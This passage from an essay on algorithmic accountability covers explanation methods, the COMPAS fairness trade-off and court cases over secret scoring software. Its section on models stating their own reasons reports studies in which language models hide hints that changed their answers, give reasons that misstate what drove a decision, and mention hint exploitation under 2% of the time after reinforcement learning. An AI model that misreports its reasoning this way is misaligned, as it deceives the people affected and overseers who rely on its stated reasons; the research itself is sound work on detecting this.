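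A forum has more reason to worry about the choices made before the calculation. Suppose the bank replaces the applicant's income with the typical income in her own, poorer town, and the two scores that involve a changed income become 0.60 and 0.30. The same calculation now gives 17 points for low income and 37 for the missed payment. The main reason for the refusal has changed, although the applicant, the model and her score are the same. Both versions are true, since each describes a real comparison, but the bank chose which comparison to make. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns of further uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

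LIME can still be very useful for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right 94% of the time on messages outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would know that the accuracy figure was misleading and could fix the data.

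### Explanations that contradict each other

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while another showed that it had favoured approval.

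Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods of explaining the same predictions. In one test, they trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS's high and low risk labels from seven facts about each defendant. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, with 20 facts per applicant, and worse still on news articles. On images, however, LIME agreed closely with a version of SHAP, a popular method that compares a case with others from a reference population.

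Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The data scientists had no good way of deciding, and in 86% of responses they either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. Some measure how the score responds to a tiny change in the input, and others measure how the case differs from an average one, so their results needn't match. This defence of the methods is more useful to an engineer, who knows which quantity she wants, than to a forum. A judge who receives one explanation probably won't know that another reputable method would have named a different main reason. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would benefit the forum if the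 methods agreed because the model had become simpler. Otherwise, the training might just remove a useful warning sign.

### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on whether the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have the same interests. In a cooperative context they do. For example, a company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer wants the same thing as the doctors who use it, so it will look for the most informative explanation. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial context. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank is better off giving one that she can't contest.

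The bank can get one without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, any reference data, and the model itself, and each choice can change the result. One common type of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant above already has two, since either a typical income or a clean record would have brought her score below 0.50. Bordt and colleagues tested how much choice a bank has and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data.

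They also found that two models trained on the same diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but that SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of a model trained on random labels, so an explanation can look sensible even if the model has learned nothing.

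Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason. That seems right about how much each factor counted, as the two answers in the loan example suggest. But some other questions about a decision have factual answers. For example, anyone who can query the bank's model can find out whether it would have approved the same application with a different postcode.

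An examiner must be able to query a model even to check that an explanation belongs to it. With that access, she can test the model's decisions directly, using her own data and measures of discrimination, so Bordt and colleagues think she should ignore the company's explanations altogether.

This is good advice for a regulator, but an individual applicant usually can't query the bank's model, and a poor explanation may be her only lead. If it lists a missed payment and she never missed one, she has found an error worth contesting. A rule that fixed the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance would also reduce the bank's freedom, although the bank would still choose the model.

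### Models that state their own reasons

Language models can give reasons for their answers on request, and many also write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers often test whether these explanations are faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

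In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement was most common for hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%), and least common for hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

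These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers plant the hints and count the mentions, so anyone quoting a faithfulness rate should say how it was measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that his more explicit hints are part of the reason. His results also varied with the counting method. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, a judge model that looked for reasoning that depended on the hint found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases. A procedure that accepted any matching phrase, and sent only the remaining responses to judges, found it in 97.3% of the same cases.

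Someone who receives a decision may see only the final answer, which tends to disclose less than the reasoning text. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer, which gave them little reason to mention the hint. Either way, a forum that asks for the reasoning text will learn much more than one that accepts the answer. In a second analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8% of cases.

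Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text about a huge calculation has to leave things out. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had mattered even though it omitted the hint. They also let each model try again. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints in the question's metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

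Their distinction matters for research, but less for a forum. If a witness describes several true considerations but omits the decisive one, the account is incomplete rather than false, but the court will still reach the wrong conclusion. Asking for 16 accounts doesn't solve this, because a forum that doesn't already know about the hint can't tell which one to believe.

Artificial hints are also very different from lending decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one attribute of an application at a time. One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion to otherwise identical loan applications. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion only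 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and tolerable in the other.

The effect is small, the applications were synthetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer a leading model. But someone reading either decision alone would have found nothing to object to. Arcuschin and colleagues found the pattern only by comparing decisions, the method Bordt and colleagues recommend.

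### What stated reasons are worth as evidence

The best case for taking these reasons seriously comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They consider hint tests a poor guide to the strongest models, which are less and less likely to fall for the hints. Their own test starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model decides, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

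$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

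All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that outsiders can't infer.

The gap was small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and those from other models scored 31.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that any capable model could have given after seeing the case and the answer, and a forum could get such reasons from its own expert.

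Between 5% and 15% of explanations were also highly misleading, in that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas like this one (6.0%) and most informative on diabetes (42.8%). Decisions that people want to contest probably resemble the dilemmas more often than the diagnoses. Mayne and colleagues add that their measure is an average, and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport.

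It isn't clear that better models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young found no strong relationship between size and acknowledging hints. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better in one family of open models, but found no clear trend among proprietary ones. The three tests measure different abilities, so all the results may be right.

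An advantage of a model that explains itself is that a forum can ask it follow-up questions. This is less like questioning a witness than it seems, because the model generates each answer as new text and may answer differently on another run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision. An examiner should therefore keep the original output and rerun the case without the request for reasons, to see whether the decision changes.

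The organisation that sets up a model also has some control over the reasons the model gives. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, gave three small open models dilemmas such as whether to reveal that a manager had favoured an unqualified candidate. They fine-tuned (trained further) one version of each model on fair conduct and another on self-serving conduct. They also varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a model.

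Without special instructions, the ordinary version of Meta's LLaMA mostly gave rules or moral principles as its reasons. After the self-serving training, 85% of its stated reasons were self-interested, such as protecting someone's reputation. A system prompt that stressed honesty turned all of them back into moral principles, and a prompt with the opposite message made 85% of the ordinary version's reasons self-interested. The training had less effect on Alibaba's Qwen, and about 70% of its reasons remained moral. The samples are small, since the researchers hand-coded 180 LLaMA responses across nine conditions, so 85% is 17 responses out of 20.

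Nguyen and colleagues conclude that forums should treat a model's stated reasons as testimony, even if they are post hoc, because holding an actor to account means judging the account it offers and not its hidden thoughts. This goes too far, because a court judges testimony partly by checking it against other evidence and can punish a witness who lies, whereas here the party under examination may have written the system prompt. The training also changed what the models chose to do, so the experiment doesn't show that an operator can attach any reason to a fixed decision. A narrower version of their proposal holds up well. If an operator has to keep the stated reasons together with the system prompt and the fine-tuning records, an investigator can ask who configured the model to reason that way, and that person can answer.

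### Choices that no single case reveals

Even a faithful account of one decision would leave out much of what an actor has to justify. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in Florida's courts to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. A short derivation shows why a tool can rarely meet both standards of fairness.

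Take one group of $N$ people and a tool that labels some of them high risk. Four quantities matter:

- $p$, the *base rate*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- $\text{PPV}$, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- $\text{FNR}$, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to label.
- $\text{FPR}$, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the label anyway.

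The group contains $Np$ reoffenders, and the tool correctly labels $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. By the definition of PPV, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong labels for every correct one, so the number of wrong labels is

$$Np\,(1-\text{FNR}) \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Dividing this by the $N(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

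If a tool has the same PPV and the same FNR in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ, unless it never labels anyone wrongly or never labels a reoffender at all. For example, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.40, and a base rate of 0.3 gives about 0.17.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
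| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend, with a high-risk label | 200 | 120 |
| Share of labels that are right (PPV) | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 300 = 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled (FPR) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 ≈ 17% |

A person in the first group who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label as one in the second. The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep the label equally reliable, but the tool would then miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the second group. Or they could set both error rates at 40% in both groups, but the label would then be right 60% of the time in the first group and only 39% in the second.

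*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the fairness criteria in the dispute cannot all hold when base rates differ. Better engineering removes the conflict only if it makes predictions close to perfect. The base rates are also open to question. Busuioc describes how heavy policing of an area produces more arrests, which then enter the data as evidence of more crime. A company that defends unequal error rates by pointing to unequal base rates should therefore expect questions about where those rates came from.

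The result doesn't excuse the designers. A forum can still demand to know which definition of fairness they chose, who approved the choice and whom it disadvantages, even though it can't reasonably demand that a tool meet every definition. Busuioc objects that computer scientists argued over COMPAS's standard of fairness after courts had begun using the tool, and says that those responsible for criminal justice should have debated it beforehand.

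Neither LIME nor a model's stated reasons would have revealed the disparity, because each explains a single defendant's score and the disparity appears only across thousands of defendants. ProPublica's journalists found it by comparing scores with what the defendants later did, while the source code remained secret.

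## Trade secrets in courts and public administration

A defendant who disputes his COMPAS score can't compare thousands of cases as ProPublica did. He has only his own case, so he needs to know how the tool calculated his score. The company that sells the tool may say that the calculation is a trade secret.

### How a secrecy claim proceeds

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out three conditions that information must meet to count as a trade secret in EU law. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American definitions are similar. A firm does not have to register a trade secret, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy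 does, whereas a patent expires and requires the inventor to publish the invention. A firm can use both for one product. Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, patented its DNA-analysis program TrueAllele but left the source code out of the patent documents.

When competitors sue each other, the owner of the trade secret is usually one of the parties. In a citizen's challenge to a public decision, the software tends to belong to a supplier outside the case, and the public body passes on the supplier's objection to disclosure.

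*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, shows how a trade secret claim proceeds. Pickett, who was charged with murder, wanted TrueAllele's source code. In New Jersey, whoever resists disclosure must first show that the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. The owner may then withhold it, unless that would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The burden then shifts to the defendant to show a particular need for the material. The judge considers whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, how specific the request is, how the court could protect the secret, and anything unusual about the case.

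The second burden is hard to meet because the defendant has to explain why he needs something he has never seen. Pickett's lawyers met it with a detailed statement from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two similar programs. In an earlier case about ballistics software, the same court had set aside a disclosure order because nothing in the record yet showed that the defence needed the algorithms. A defendant who can't afford an expert will probably fail to meet this burden.

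A judge who accepts that the secret is real and that the defendant needs it has options between publishing it and withholding it. The judge can examine the material alone, which lawyers call *in camera* review. This protects the secret well, but nobody is there to point out what the judge has missed, and few judges can read source code. Alternatively, a *protective order* can let the defence's lawyers and experts inspect the material while forbidding them to use it for anything else or pass it on. Similarly, EU rules on trade-secret litigation let a court restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

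### A score that nobody in court could explain

The courts used none of these options in the best-known case about COMPAS, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

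The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were relevant to the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the developer, did not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors or turns them into a score. Loomis received a document containing a chart with three bars and a list of 21 questions with his answers. The judge had the same document, and the state's lawyers seem to have known little more. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared each offender with a group of the same sex. Neither side could prove its claim. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate, without establishing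 which side was right.

Loomis relied on a 1977 decision in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because it rested partly on information that the defence had never seen. The Wisconsin judges thought his case was different because he could check whether the answers behind his score were right, including the one that recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could also use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong.

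This reasoning wrongly assumes that checking the inputs is nearly as good as checking the calculation. A Dutch offender assessed with OxRec could have confirmed every answer on the questionnaire and still received a wrong score, because the fault was in the formulas. The argument that other evidence might contradict the score is also weaker than it sounds, since a score from one to ten is not specific enough to refute.

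The judges upheld the use of the score mainly because they concluded that it had not determined the sentence. At a later hearing, the trial judge had said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and they accepted this. But he was describing his own reasoning after Loomis had challenged it, and at sentencing he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons. His account may well have been honest, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Even so, a court would normally want to test an explanation given after the event.

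The ruling forbids judges in future cases to use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the developer has invoked secrecy, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warnings do not indicate how far a judge should discount the score because of the missing information.

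Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, though anyone else would find it hard to tell which a judge had done. Justice Abrahamson admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on its history and accuracy, but the majority refused without giving a reason.

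Nothing suggests that Northpointe would have revealed the weights in that brief. But the court could have asked for them, and the majority never discussed whether an expert might examine them in confidence.

### Dropping the score and leaving the secret alone

A year later, a federal court in Texas considered another secret score, and the public body made much the same defence. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned a system that rated teachers by their students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a program called EVAAS. It compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

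$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{EVAAS score}}{\text{standard error of that score}}$$

The district rated teachers who scored about −2 or lower as ineffective. A teacher with −2.01 therefore got a different rating from one with −1.99, although the teachers' expert pointed out that the difference between those scores is meaningless.

SAS withheld the algorithm from both the school district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to, and it conceded that no teacher could reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district said it would not correct a mistaken score in isolation. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's ratings. The judge concluded that the accuracy of each score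 depended on the accuracy of all the others, so a teacher would need everybody's data to check her own score.

He drew on an older case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court ruled this unfair even though they had been able to question the laboratory's director. The Houston teachers were in a similar position, since they had general descriptions of the method but no way to test the result.

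The district argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal, an argument that had succeeded in Wisconsin. The Houston judge looked at the district's policies and was not persuaded. The school board had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective.

The outcomes differ partly because the two courts accepted different kinds of evidence. In Wisconsin, the decision-maker's assurance was enough, whereas in Houston the judge compared the assurance with written targets. The legal setting also mattered, because Loomis had to prove that the judge had relied on something improper, while the teachers only had to show that their claim deserved a trial. The Houston evidence was less one-sided than the ruling suggests. In the three years for which the district reported figures, 20% to 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective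 left, so most kept their jobs.

A judge in the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm and cannot give people a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. This remedy avoids the argument about confidentiality. The court did not order SAS to disclose anything, but the school district has to find a way of judging teachers that it can defend.

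The teachers lost their other claims. The judge objected to the lack of any check on the scores, not to their quality, because he thought a government may constitutionally use a blunt tool. The case then settled, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The union was on the winning side, but its account is plausible because the district had already stopped using EVAAS in 2016.

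### Inspecting the code under a protective order

A prosecutor has less incentive to drop the evidence in a murder case. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Officers arrested Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA on them was too sparse or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on both items.

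The program reports a *likelihood ratio*:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the defendant contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant's DNA is in the sample than if an unrelated person's is there instead. To estimate the two probabilities, the software has to model how DNA from several people overlaps, how fragments go missing and how stray ones get in. A mistake in modelling any of these can change the ratio, and a jury would have no way of noticing.

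Before the trial, a judge had to decide whether scientists generally accepted the method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code for that hearing. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the state's expert witness, replied that the code would be of little use because it had about 170,000 lines, which would take someone eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He pointed instead to more than 30 validation studies.

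Cybergenetics did offer an inspection, with a company representative present and video recording throughout. Its first offer was far stricter than the order that the defence proposed:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten only, and the expert hands them over | Notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Equipment | A computer that accepts no storage devices, with no phones or tablets in the room | A stand-alone computer from the company, with the software the review needs |
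| Who may not inspect | Developers of competing products and anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in one | Developers of competing products and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in one |
| Penalty for a breach | The expert accepts all the consequences, including an automatic fine of $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions |

The company later agreed to let the expert keep the notes, but kept most of its other conditions. Adams objected that he could not test the program properly without running it, or consult biologists and statisticians without email, and he doubted that any expert would accept the liability. Excluding people with a research interest might also have ruled out some of the best-qualified reviewers. The terms nominally gave access, and the trial judge treated the state as willing to provide it when he refused the defence's request.

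The Appellate Division reversed his decision and ordered access, under a suitable protective order, to the code and the records of its development, including bug reports, change logs and tests. A reviewer can use these records to work out where to look, which partly answers Perlin's point about the 170,000 lines. Criminal Legal News reports that the judges wanted the protective order to have "teeth" and listed licence suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt among the possible sanctions.

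The judges gave heavy weight to problems with other DNA programs. New York City's medical examiner had used one called FST in thousands of prosecutions before a federal judge ordered disclosure of its code. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that FST did not follow the method described in sworn testimony and published papers, and that it contained an undisclosed function that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The city phased the program out. Heimdahl and Matthews also counted at least 13 coding faults in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. One fault affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios.

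Heimdahl and Matthews were arguing for disclosure, and STRmix's developers complained that the court had described their program incorrectly. Errors in one company's program show that published validation studies can miss faults that a code review finds, though they don't prove that another company's program has any. TrueAllele's studies had further weaknesses. All but one of the 36 that the state produced involved current or former Cybergenetics employees or law enforcement agencies. According to Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, all 36 also predated the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case.

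Other American courts had admitted TrueAllele evidence without seeing the code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by the number of these rulings, because later courts had relied on an early one without examining its reasoning.

Their own holding is fairly narrow. It covers new DNA software at a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough for a jury, and only if the defendant shows a need. Loomis couldn't have made the same argument, because Wisconsin's rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing and there was no such hearing. A defendant may therefore have a stronger claim to inspect software that helps convict him than software that influences how long he stays in prison.

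### What European law requires a company to explain

The stakes were much lower in the case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she might not be able to pay. She asked how the assessment had reached this result. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score based on an "equal weighting" of certain data about her, but that score suggested her credit was very good. The company claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

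An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated for other people over the surrounding year, so she could check whether it had applied the same rule to everyone.

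The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that she had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company has to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula on its own is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A description of every step is not enough either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

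If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The judges ruled that a country cannot decide the question in advance.

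Under this procedure somebody other than the company sees the secret, which closes one of the gaps in the Wisconsin case. This also matters for the quality of the explanation, because a company that answers with a counterfactual, as the judges suggested, can often choose which one to give. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) warns of this problem and distinguishes disclosure, where outsiders see the original material, from explanation, where the provider decides what to tell them and nobody checks whether it is true. The paper argues that explanation has been displacing disclosure in European AI law, and that it makes secrecy look acceptable.

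The Luxembourg ruling gives CK only an explanation, but it provides for the check that Busuioc and colleagues found missing. The check's usefulness will depend on whether the authority tests the explanation against the confidential material or only decides how much of that material to pass on.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the same court interpreted this broadly, ruling that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. But as Busuioc notes, algorithms in government more often inform a human decision than replace it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of those cases. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it.

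### Public records and purchasing

People can also ask for software under freedom-of-information laws, without waiting for a decision to harm them. The most important recent victory came in Spain. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

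The BOSCO ruling goes further than the New Jersey ruling in one respect, because Civio did not have to show that it needed the code to defend anyone. The case for secrecy was also weaker, since BOSCO applies eligibility rules that the government had already published, and the government was not competing to sell the program.

Records requests often fail when a private company owns the software, because freedom-of-information laws generally cover only what a public body holds. The Houston school district, which bought EVAAS scores from SAS, told people who asked about EVAAS that it did not have the company's proprietary information. The district had bought the scores but not the means of producing them, so it had nothing in its files to release.

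Even when an agency holds the requested documents, it may take no position on whether they should be disclosed. In 2017 someone asked the Houston district for the bids in a tender and the scores it had given them. According to the Texas Attorney General's *OR2017-07491* (2017), the district took no position on whether the material was exempt and pointed to the proprietary interests of others. Under Texas law, a company's objection is not enough to keep a document secret. The Attorney General has explained in another ruling that the exemption requires specific factual evidence of a trade secret, and that a confidentiality agreement is not enough by itself. That rule is sensible, because otherwise an agency and its supplier could exempt a document just by agreeing to.

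Much of the problem therefore starts with purchasing. Busuioc and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authorities assessed childcare benefit claims with a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Victims who tried to challenge it were told that officials had no access to its inputs. An agency in that position can't give reasons even if it wants to, so a court that orders it to explain itself will learn very little.

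Agencies can avoid some of this ignorance without access to trade secrets by comparing a tool's predictions with what happened afterwards, as ProPublica did. New York State studied COMPAS this way and found it satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review advised the prison service against using it for individuals. A 2010 study there found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and still hadn't completed its own study four years later, for reasons other than secrecy.

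An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The contract could require the supplier to correct individual errors, report changes to the software and let a court's experts inspect it under agreed conditions. Houston's contract evidently didn't provide for cheap corrections. Some suppliers may charge more for such terms, and the teachers' union's remark about contractors suggests that some may refuse them. An agency that can't get these terms at least learns that it may be unable to defend its decisions later.

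### What secrecy protects

The commercial case for secrecy is reasonable, but it is a case against publishing the code, and Pickett had not asked for publication. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would find his code valuable. If code became public in every criminal case that used it, a company might not recover its development costs. At the hearing, New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure to the defence would not harm the state's case. The judges observed that if the code has no harmful defects, everyone benefits from finding that out before the trial.

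Another argument for secrecy is that people who know the rules will game them. Whether they can depends on what the rules measure. COMPAS's risk scores rest largely on criminal history, and defendants cannot change their past arrests. But if a system selects tax returns for inspection, a dishonest taxpayer who knew the threshold could stay just below it. Even then, the argument applies to telling taxpayers, not to letting an expert check the system in confidence.

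Companies can also use secrecy to evade rules. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote software to make its cars' emissions look lower in regulators' tests than in normal use. A regulator that measured the exhaust only during the official test would have missed the higher emissions.

In defending the secrecy of BOSCO's code, the Spanish government argued that published code helps attackers find weaknesses. This concern has become more serious now that AI can find software flaws in large numbers, which also gives an agency more reason to have somebody independent look for them first. Again, a confidential inspection meets most of the concern, provided the inspectors keep the code safe.

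Chesterman concludes that proprietary opacity poses no new problem for the law, because a court can order disclosure. Courts do have that power, but a court has to be willing to use it, the defendant needs an expert, and the terms have to let the expert examine the system properly. The order also has to cover the right material, which for a neural network means the weights and probably the training data as well as the code. The terms of these orders still draw complaints in commercial litigation too. Bob Zeidman, an expert witness in software disputes, argues in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026) that parties with weak cases exploit outdated orders to gain an unfair advantage.

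Protective orders can also keep people outside a case from learning about faults found in it, a drawback that neither side in New Jersey had much reason to raise. The defence's own proposal would have confined the material to Pickett's case and kept all filings under seal. If his expert had found a serious fault, the next defendant might have had to hire another expert to find it again, and a crime laboratory in another state might never have heard of it. By contrast, a federal judge later unsealed FST's code, so people outside the original case could examine it too.

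## What AI developers show to outside evaluators and to the public

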